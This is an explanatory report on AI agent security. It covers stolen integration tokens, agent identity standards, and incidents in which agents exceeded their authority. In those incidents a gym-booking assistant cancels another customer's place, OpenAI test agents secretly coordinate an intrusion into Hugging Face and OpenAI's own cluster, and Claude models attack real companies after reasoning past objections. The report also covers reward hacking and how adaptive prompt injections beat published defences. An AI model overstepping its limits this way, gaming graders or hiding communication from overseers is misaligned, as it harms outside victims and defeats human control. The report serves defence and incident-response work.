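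The procurement case is invented. Two documented breaches took the simpler route of stolen tokens.

Salesloft makes software for sales teams, and its Drift product runs AI chatbots on companies' websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records about their own customers. Attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that made these connections, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. They then used the tokens to take data from the customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), dated this data theft from 8 August to at least 18 August, and Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Some of the companies believe the attackers wanted contact details and support records to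 use in later attacks.

Customers learned late that the tokens had been stolen. On 20 August, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which cancels the old tokens, but Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the notice did not mention the theft. Google warned customers on 26 August. It also said that the incident involved no flaw in Salesforce's platform. The platform had accepted tokens that its customers had approved.

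The second breach reached Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications for other businesses. Vercel traced the incident to Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. From Context.ai, the attacker moved to the employee's Google Workspace account and then to Vercel's internal systems. The breach exposed environment variables, settings in which developers often store passwords and keys, for what the security company Trend Micro calls a reportedly limited subset of customer projects. Trend Micro dates the original infection at Context.ai to about February 2026, roughly two months before Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April. Vercel has also found a small number of compromised customer accounts that it believes are unrelated to the breach.

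The harm passed from Context.ai to Vercel and then to Vercel's customers, who may never have heard of Context.ai. As described, neither attack required deceiving a model. Any product holding the same tokens would have created the same exposure, so the two breaches are evidence about integrations more than about autonomous behaviour. AI tools may still add to the problem, because they become more useful with each account a customer connects, which leaves their makers holding many tokens.

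### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds working examples of good security from commercial products. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose such a project for agent identity and ask the public what it should cover. Their questions include what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should last beyond a single task. They also ask how an agent can prove it has authority for a particular action, and how a company can trace that action back to a person's approval.

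The planned result is a practice guide with a worked implementation. The first phase would cover agents inside an organisation and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It would cover the shop's refund agent but not a customer's personal agent that writes to the shop to demand a refund. NIST acknowledges in its August post that the consumer side is harder. A company has little control over its customers' agents and may be unable to tell an agent from a person if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways to sign in without passwords, is looking at giving agents their own credentials, linked to their users, but that work is at an early stage.

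The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a November talk. The demonstration project was still at the planning stage then. The August post draws on those responses. It mainly argues that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents, including shared logins and permanent keys, even though good standards for preventing them already exist. Booth (2026) continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. On 15 September, NIST (2026) also finalised its general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

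Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the US government also had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### What the identity protocols contribute

Three of the standards in the concept paper deal with different parts of the problem:

| Standard | What it establishes | For the refund agent |
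|---|---|---|
| OpenID Connect | Which person signed in | Maria approved the connection |
| OAuth | What a program may do | The agent may issue refunds |
| SPIFFE | Which running program is making a request | The request comes from the shop's refund agent |

Many agents already use OAuth, because the Model Context Protocol uses it as the main method of authorising access. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth by adding an identity token, issued by a sign-in provider, confirming that a particular person has signed in. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each running program an identity that it can prove cryptographically, so nobody has to store a permanent password for it.

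An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it. An extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a secret key that the program keeps and uses to sign each request. A thief would then need the key as well as the token. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, replaces broad scopes with specific permissions. For example, an agent could get permission to refund up to $40 on a single order instead of a general right to make refunds.

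Companies cannot always use the better methods. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation reported that direct access to most commercial language models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key. A shop that uses short-lived tokens for its mailbox and payment account would therefore still have to protect a permanent key for the model, or pay for an intermediary system that keeps the key away from the agent.

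### Why delegation through several agents is hard

OAuth assumes that one person gives one program access, but agents can pass work to other agents, including some that belong to other companies. In one of the OpenID Foundation's examples, a request goes from a person through a personal agent and a specialised agent to an outside service's agent. The request that reaches the last service in the chain may identify only "Agent D", and not the person or the agents in between.

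A sound chain of delegation would record everyone who passed the request on and reduce the authority at each step. Suppose Maria may approve refunds of up to $500. She gives her assistant agent authority for $200, and the assistant gives the refund agent authority for $40 on one order. It is easier for the assistant to hand over its own token, but the refund agent can then spend up to $200, and the payment provider cannot tell that a second agent is involved. The developers of OAuth are working on an extension called Transaction Tokens, which would carry the details of a request along the chain and help to narrow the authority at each step. The foundation reported in March that few systems had implemented it.

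Agents that serve a group raise a problem that shorter chains would not solve. The foundation describes an agent in a chat channel with twelve members who have different permissions. Limiting the agent to what all twelve may do could make it almost useless to everyone once a trainee joins. If the agent may instead do anything that at least one member may do, the trainee can ask it for something only the manager is allowed to do, and the agent becomes a confused deputy. OAuth cannot express either rule.

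It is also unclear what counts as the same agent, and whether an agent keeps its identity after an update. Two agents running on the same model can behave very differently because their standing instructions differ, and current identity standards do not record that difference. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports on a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth, where participants discussed how OAuth's identifiers blur the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. This difference matters more for a sub-agent that exists for only a few minutes.

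When agents work across companies, each company must also decide whose credentials to accept. A shop, for example, would need some basis for trusting a courier's agent. Today companies often keep lists of approved partners by hand. The OpenID Foundation proposes a shared system of signed records and suggests OpenID Federation as one way to build it. The foundation has an interest in promoting OpenID Federation, which is its own standard, but it also points out a practical problem with the lists, which become unmanageable as the number of partners grows.

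Better records reduce privacy. The foundation wants every log entry to identify the agent, the person or organisation behind it and the specific permission that allowed the action. Flanagan worries that such details could let different services link a person's activities. For instance, an agent's request for a flight might reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the traveller is hiding from an employer. Flanagan points out that a service can often check whether an agent has authority without learning who gave it. That would protect the traveller from the airline, but an investigator would then need another way to find the person responsible.

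Even a complete chain of authorisation records would not reveal a prompt injection. If hidden text in a customer's email causes a wrongful refund, the records will correctly show that Maria authorised her assistant and that the assistant authorised the refund agent.

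## Harmful actions that no attacker ordered

An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody has tricked it or stolen its credentials, by pursuing a legitimate task in a way its owner never approved. The harm has ranged from one person losing a place in a gym class to a break-in at another company.

### A gym booking in Australia

On 10 August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported what happened when Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, asked his personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant was OpenClaw, an agent program running on Anthropic's Claude (Sharma, 2026, *AI agent hacks gym booking system*).

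A Chinese news report, 紫牛新闻's *澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (2026), retells the ABC story in the most detail. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a popular class and asked whether the assistant could move him to the top. Within minutes, it had found a flaw that let it book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also tested a second flaw by cancelling the place of the customer at the top of the list, which moved Andrew up to third.

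Andrew told the assistant to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. The booking system had let it remove another customer but not add one, so that person would have to rejoin at the back of the queue. The assistant apologised and said it should have run a simulated test instead. Andrew then had it write to the software's maker about the flaw.

Andrew had asked a question, and he had not mentioned other customers. But nobody moves up a waiting list unless someone ahead drops out, so removing people satisfied the wording of his request. A human assistant would have known without being told that this was unacceptable. GovTechReview's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that Australia's cyber security agency connected the case with specification gaming. The gym case involved both ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries, which the agency listed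 among the factors that make such behaviour more likely.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models with ExploitGym. In this test, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a secret string of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left off the safeguards that limit hacking in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

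OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents from 7 July. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

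OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also used four accounts belonging to other people elsewhere online, as OpenAI (2026) had disclosed in July. From 13 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

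OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what that meant. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and connected the two events the next day.

### Why the agents attacked

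In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and wrote that they had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions. In August, Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be broken into in the intended way, which its developers did not plan. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving anything. They had also read a paper about the test and concluded from it that a grader would check their records and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems held clues about how to fool this grader.

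OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed days earlier, so the attack did not improve their scores. They were attempting a shortcut based on a false belief about their environment.

The evidence on motive does not entirely rule out OpenAI's first explanation. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in finding solutions or records of other attempts. The categories overlap, and an AI model sorted the agents.

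Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI describes one that paused because it had no permission to harm real systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused, but of the 533 already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

OpenAI now names four patterns behind the incident: cheating on tasks, persistence when a task seems impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. Its figures support the second pattern. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

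Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on AI agents for much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and sometimes took on the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, which excluded the later intrusion into its own network. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come from the message board itself, but the account of why the agents acted is less reliable.

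### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases among 141,006 test runs in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August while gathering records for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

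In each case, the model was given a fictional scenario and told to break into a target machine and find a flag. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. The model was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Its instructions set no limits on where it could look.

| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
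|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
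| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Mythos 5's package was publicly available for about an hour before the registry removed it. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used that company's leaked credentials to access one of its databases. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later dismissed this objection, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

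### From a faulty test to faulty reasoning

At first, Anthropic mostly blamed the way the tests had been set up. Its models had been told to attack and falsely assured that everything they could reach was simulated, so they arguably had reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both weak operational security and the models' behaviour. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

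By then, staff had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Staff also showed single pieces of the same evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding run. Those copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

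Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It calls the second fault recklessness, meaning that the model kept trying to finish its task even when this could cause harm. The experiments are better evidence than the model's explanations because they compare the model's actions under different conditions.

The same method gave different results for the other two models. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its mistake was more about whether it had permission than about whether the situation was real. The research model had looked like the good example in July because it stopped on its own, but it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

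In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better but were still willing about 30% of the time. They took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the 30% figure may not predict what they would do to a real company.

Anthropic's cases were more contained than OpenAI's. Each run involved one model that stuck to its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The gym case is a reason for some caution, since Andrew's assistant also ran on Claude and was doing an everyday errand, although the harm was far smaller. The problem is also not limited to misconfigured tests.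 The UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was meant to have internet access.

### Training that rewards shortcuts

Both companies trace part of the problem to reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it towards the behaviour that scored well. If a model can pass a task by cheating, the training strengthens the cheating, which is known as reward hacking. Tasks that nobody can pass honestly are worse, because only cheating earns a reward.

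OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. As the run went on, agents searched more often for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication arose from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

Anthropic tested the idea directly by training a model on 80 sets of tasks that it knew a model could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training did not go nearly as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that such training can cause the behaviour, but it doesn't establish that such training caused the real incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for what Mythos 5 did, and biased reasoning did not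 become more common during its training runs.

A company that rents a model cannot inspect any of this. The shop with the refund agent would find out how its model responds to an impossible task only when the model encountered one, for instance when the payment provider rejected a refund that the shop had instructed the model to make. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when they cannot complete a task.

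### Control incidents and near-misses

In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an incident in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set. Those limits, explicit or implicit, are policies, controls or security measures that define the scope of the task or keep it under human oversight. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if no outsider is affected.

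An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose the refund agent found the owner's all-purpose payment key and planned to use it, but an employee shut the agent down first. The shop would have lost no money, but it would have learned that the agent could get the key.

The word "implicit" is important for Anthropic's cases because Anthropic's instructions never ruled out real companies as targets, but nobody running the tests intended an attack on one. The gym case is harder to classify because the assistant broke the gym's limits, and the definition covers only limits that the operator imposed. The removal would count if Andrew had implicitly expected his assistant to leave other customers alone, and if one lost place on a waiting list is "significant".

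In its press release, NSA (2026) described a control incident more loosely, as a significant action with real-world impact outside the user's intent. The gym case fits this description more easily because the description does not depend on whose rules the agent broke.

### When an injection is only half the cause

NIST, NSA and CISA add in a footnote to the definition that actions caused by a prompt injection, which they count as instructed, are not the primary cause of a control incident. Separating instructed from uninstructed actions is useful because they need different fixes. An operator responding to an injection looks for the attacker and the route they used, whereas the fault behind an uninstructed action lies in the task, the model or the limits around it.

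Some cases would involve both an attacker's instruction and harmful actions that the attacker did not order. For example, the refund agent might read an email with a hidden instruction to refund $400 on somebody else's order. It tries, but its key allows only $100. It then searches the shop's files, finds the owner's all-purpose key and uses it to pay the $400. The attacker ordered the refund but not the search, and may not have known that the second key existed.

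The use of the owner's key looks uninstructed under the main definition, because neither the shop nor the attacker directed it, but instructed under the footnote, because it resulted from the injection. The words "primary cause" suggest that the agencies would classify the whole event by what set it off. If the shop relied only on that classification, it would block the sender but keep an agent that searches for keys whenever a system refuses it access. A persistent but honest customer could then trigger the same behaviour. The shop would do better to record the injection and the control incident as separate failures and fix both.

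The Hugging Face attack raises a related problem because many agents acted on requests from other agents and, as Wijk and colleagues note, may have taken these for instructions. If a fellow agent could be an "adversarial source", much of the attack would count as instructed and fall outside the definition. The agencies probably did not intend this, since they define a control incident as the work of "one or more" agents, which lets an operator treat its own agents as a group. The attack would be classified differently if an outsider had injected the first message, since hundreds of agents might then be following an attacker whose message they had never read.

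### Why the older definitions fit badly

The agencies needed a new term because the existing ones assume an intruder. NIST's request for advice on agent security drew more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026. According to a summary in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Anthropic and Microsoft argued in their comments that the definitions in federal information security law and NIST's incident response guide do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

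The first half of the legal definition covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority". But a refund agent that pays the wrong person has authority, because the shop gave it access. The second half adds violations of security policy, so a company could bring its agents under the definition by writing a policy for them. Whether the same wrongful payment counted as an incident would then depend on how detailed the company's policy was.

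Nelson (2026), a NIST computer scientist, made a similar point in a May presentation. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* sorted events by AI's role in them. Events in which AI is the victim or target fit the working definition, but those in which it has another role may not.

### Ten voluntary practices

NIST, NSA and CISA arrange their advice in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
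|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Build readiness among staff and across the organisation |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

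The advice is mainly for training and testing agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) focuses particularly on models that are not yet released or that run with reduced safeguards. Most of the summer's incidents involved such models. The practices may also apply to companies that use such agents, and NSA goes further, urging every organisation that uses the technology to adopt them. A small shop with a refund agent could follow some of the advice, such as limiting access to what the task requires, but would have little use for the advice on copies of a model's internal data.

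Several of the preparatory steps would have addressed failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The agencies recommend restricting communication between agents to intended channels, a restriction that OpenAI's agents got around. They also recommend that instructions state a task's scope and limits, which the instructions in Anthropic's tests did not do. Finally, they tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, and an operator who accepts this cannot treat one correctly configured barrier as enough.

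Organisations should also define in advance what counts as an incident or a near-miss, score its severity, and run drills. The practices that apply can depend on an incident's severity, but the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. For now, two companies could rate and respond to the same event differently.

### Notifying the government and the victims

The last stage is for an organisation to coordinate with the people and companies affected by an incident, notify government and share information publicly. These steps are voluntary, so an organisation that discloses nothing breaks no duty under the practices, though separate reporting laws may apply.

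Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies do provide for victims, both in the practice on affected parties and by asking organisations to set up channels through which outsiders can report control incidents and pass on information.

A reporting channel helps only victims who know that something has happened and whose agent did it. When Anthropic contacted the organisations in its first three cases on 27 July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything, although the earliest intrusions dated from April. Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. Hugging Face did notice its break-in, but announced it before OpenAI had traced it to OpenAI's own agents. In most of these cases, the victims depended on the company that ran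 the agent to search its records and tell them, and the practices let that company decide whether to do so.

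## Defences and their measured limits

In its January request, NIST named three layers where defences can act: the model, the software around it, and a person who oversees it. Defences at the model layer only make the model less likely to ask for a harmful action. The surrounding software can refuse to carry out such a request, and a person can refuse to approve it or can notice the damage afterwards. Some software controls can rule out particular actions completely, but the stricter ones also stop the agent from finishing some legitimate tasks.

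### Training, prompts and filters

Developers train a model to resist prompt injection by giving it many examples of outside text that contains instructions and adjusting it to favour responses that keep to the operator's task. A company that rents the model gets this protection automatically.

The company can add its own prompt techniques. Spotlighting labels the outside text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. NIST lists prompt engineering among the system-level controls, but both techniques work only if the model responds to the label or the repeated request as intended.

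A filter is a separate, usually small model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. It is easy to add because the agent's own model stays the same. Its main drawback is false alarms. For example, it might block a customer's legitimate request to "ignore my last email and cancel the other order instead" because the wording resembles an attack.

Many of these defences looked excellent when their developers tested them on fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. In each test, a program or a person proposed an injection, saw how the defended system responded and revised the attempt. Most of the twelve had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. The adaptive attacks beat most of them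 more than 90% of the time:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its origin | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text with a separate model | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text with a separate model | 71% |
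| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Two of the twelve defences mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so these two defences matter less for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

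The tests favoured the attacker in some ways. Nasr and colleagues assumed a large computing budget, and their automated attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence score. A stranger emailing the shop would have neither advantage. However, more than 500 people in an online contest together beat every defence they faced, even with limited feedback. They succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because they are cheap to run and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

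### What the 2026 tests add

Later tests using attacks that needed fewer resources also found that adapted attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones, but the gap was smaller. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to improve injections over a small number of attempts. In its tests on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard defence blocked every fixed attack but let 28% of the adapted ones succeed. The attacks also tended to work much better when the user's request was vague, so a shop that tells its agent only to "deal with refunds sensibly" may be more exposed.

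*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. The average attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on the small model Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. Both models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, whose developers report far lower rates.

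An attack that rarely succeeds on one attempt can succeed much more often when it is repeated. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in programming tasks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

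*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks against nine defensive set-ups in which the model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that succeeded used ordinary code to check each reply before it was sent, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can work well when the content to block can be specified exactly, such as a particular password. It would be harder to write code that detects an undeserved refund.

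### Least privilege, isolation and allowlists

Least privilege means that an agent gets only the access its task requires. Together with isolation and controls on the running agent, it was the most frequently recommended set of measures in the responses to NIST's request, according to the Technology Policy Institute. A company lists the agent's tasks and issues credentials that cover only those tasks. The service behind the credential then rejects any other request, regardless of the model's output. Drawing up the list takes work, and legitimate tasks fail if they are left off it.

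A credential that covers all of an agent's tasks may grant more access than any one task needs. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose narrowing the permissions further for each request. If a user asks for a new entry of $23.50, the system issues a short-lived certificate that permits one entry of about that amount, so a call for $2,350 fails.

In 306 trials with real models, the system completed no unsafe action. However, it accepted some unsafe requests as drafts for later review, at rates of 9% to 27%, and removing those drafts made the agent much less useful. The method also needs a trusted request to start from, which the refund agent usually lacks because a stranger's email triggers it.

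Isolation limits what an agent can access by running it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the company's other files and programs. The software company Cognition told NIST that it prefers virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer, to containers, which share the core of the host's operating system. A flaw in that shared core could let an agent escape its container.

A network allowlist names the addresses an agent may contact and blocks all others. It would stop the refund agent from sending the customer list to an unknown website, but not from emailing it, because the agent needs email to do its job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this limit for sandboxes in general, noting that if a company permits email, an injected instruction can lead the agent to put sensitive data in a plausible message. Isolation also depends on correct setup, as Anthropic found when its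 supposedly offline tests had an internet connection.

### Fixed limits for the refund agent

The shop can limit its losses without deciding whether any particular email is an attack. Three limits do most of the work, provided that the payment provider and the database support them:

| Fixed limit | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds of at most $100 each and $500 a day | A large loss from one email or from many | Up to $500 a day in unjustified refunds |
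| Refunds only to the card that paid for the order | Payments to an outsider's account | A customer gets money back for a false complaint |
| A separate, read-only key for the order database | Changed or deleted orders | The agent reads one customer's address and emails it to another |

The daily limit matters because an attacker can repeat a small theft. If 1% of malicious emails succeed and each success costs the shop $100, a thousand emails would cost $1,000 on average with only the limit per refund. The daily limit caps the loss at $500 a day, even if every email succeeds.

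Fixing the payee removes most of the motive for an attack. An attacker who has never bought anything from the shop could still trigger a refund to somebody else's card but would not receive the money. The read-only key helps less, because it prevents changes to the records but does not protect customers' privacy. The shop could reduce the privacy risk by restricting the email tool to sending order details only to the address on the order.

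If the scaffold checks the $100 limit, a thief who steals the payment key can bypass that check. If the provider enforces the limit, it applies to the thief as well, and to an agent that misjudges a case without any attacker.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from outside text

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning, 2025) prevents outside text from determining the agent's actions. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted material. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose Maria, the shop's employee, asks an assistant to find the order in Lee's latest email and refund its delivery charge.

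1. A planning model sees Maria's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an order number, looks up the delivery charge and refunds it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. It stores the text as a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an order number in a fixed format.
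4. The interpreter tags the number with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from the number inherits these tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, the values and their tags. It then allows or refuses the call.

If Lee's email contains a hidden instruction to send out the customer list, it may mislead the second model. But that model can only return an order number, and the program has no step that sends the list. Security specialists call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted input determines which actions the agent can take and in what order. If the interpreter works correctly, rewording the email cannot add an action.

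The email can still affect the values the program uses. The second model might return the wrong order number, and Maria's assistant would then refund the wrong order unless a policy stopped it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that blocks a payment if untrusted text supplied the recipient or the amount. The shop could satisfy this rule by taking the amount from the price field in its own database, which customers cannot edit.

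Narisetty and colleagues cite results on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace test, in which CaMeL solved 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Some tasks fail because the planning model has to write its program before it has seen any of the data. If an email mentions two orders and the program expects one, the assistant cannot simply change its plan.

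The shop's original refund agent fits this design less well than Maria's assistant, because nobody at the shop makes a request for each email. The shop would have to write or approve a standard program for ordinary refunds and pass unusual emails to an employee.

### A 2026 successor for teams of agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that its guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. One agent reads the database, which contains an injected instruction, and a coordinating agent passes the summary to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's request, so its planning model reads the injected instruction as trusted text and adds a step that emails the applicants'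 details to an outsider.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two channels for talking to another. One carries instructions, and the interpreter refuses to put anything derived from a tool's output into it. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. They tested the design with 949 attacked cases for each of five models:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
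|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered the share by 13.4 points and Multi-CaMeL by less than one further point.

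For those two models, the design reduced task completion by about 14 points to prevent attacks that succeeded at most 1.5% of the time without it. That comparison understates the benefit, because the attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might well succeed against GPT-5.5. The design mainly protects a company against attacks that nobody has tried yet. The loss in completed tasks is also likely to shrink, since stronger models lost fewer tasks.

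### Where separation works less well

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote a long program in advance, with branches for the situations it might meet. On tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do, the protected version succeeded 57% of the time with five attempts and 28% with one.

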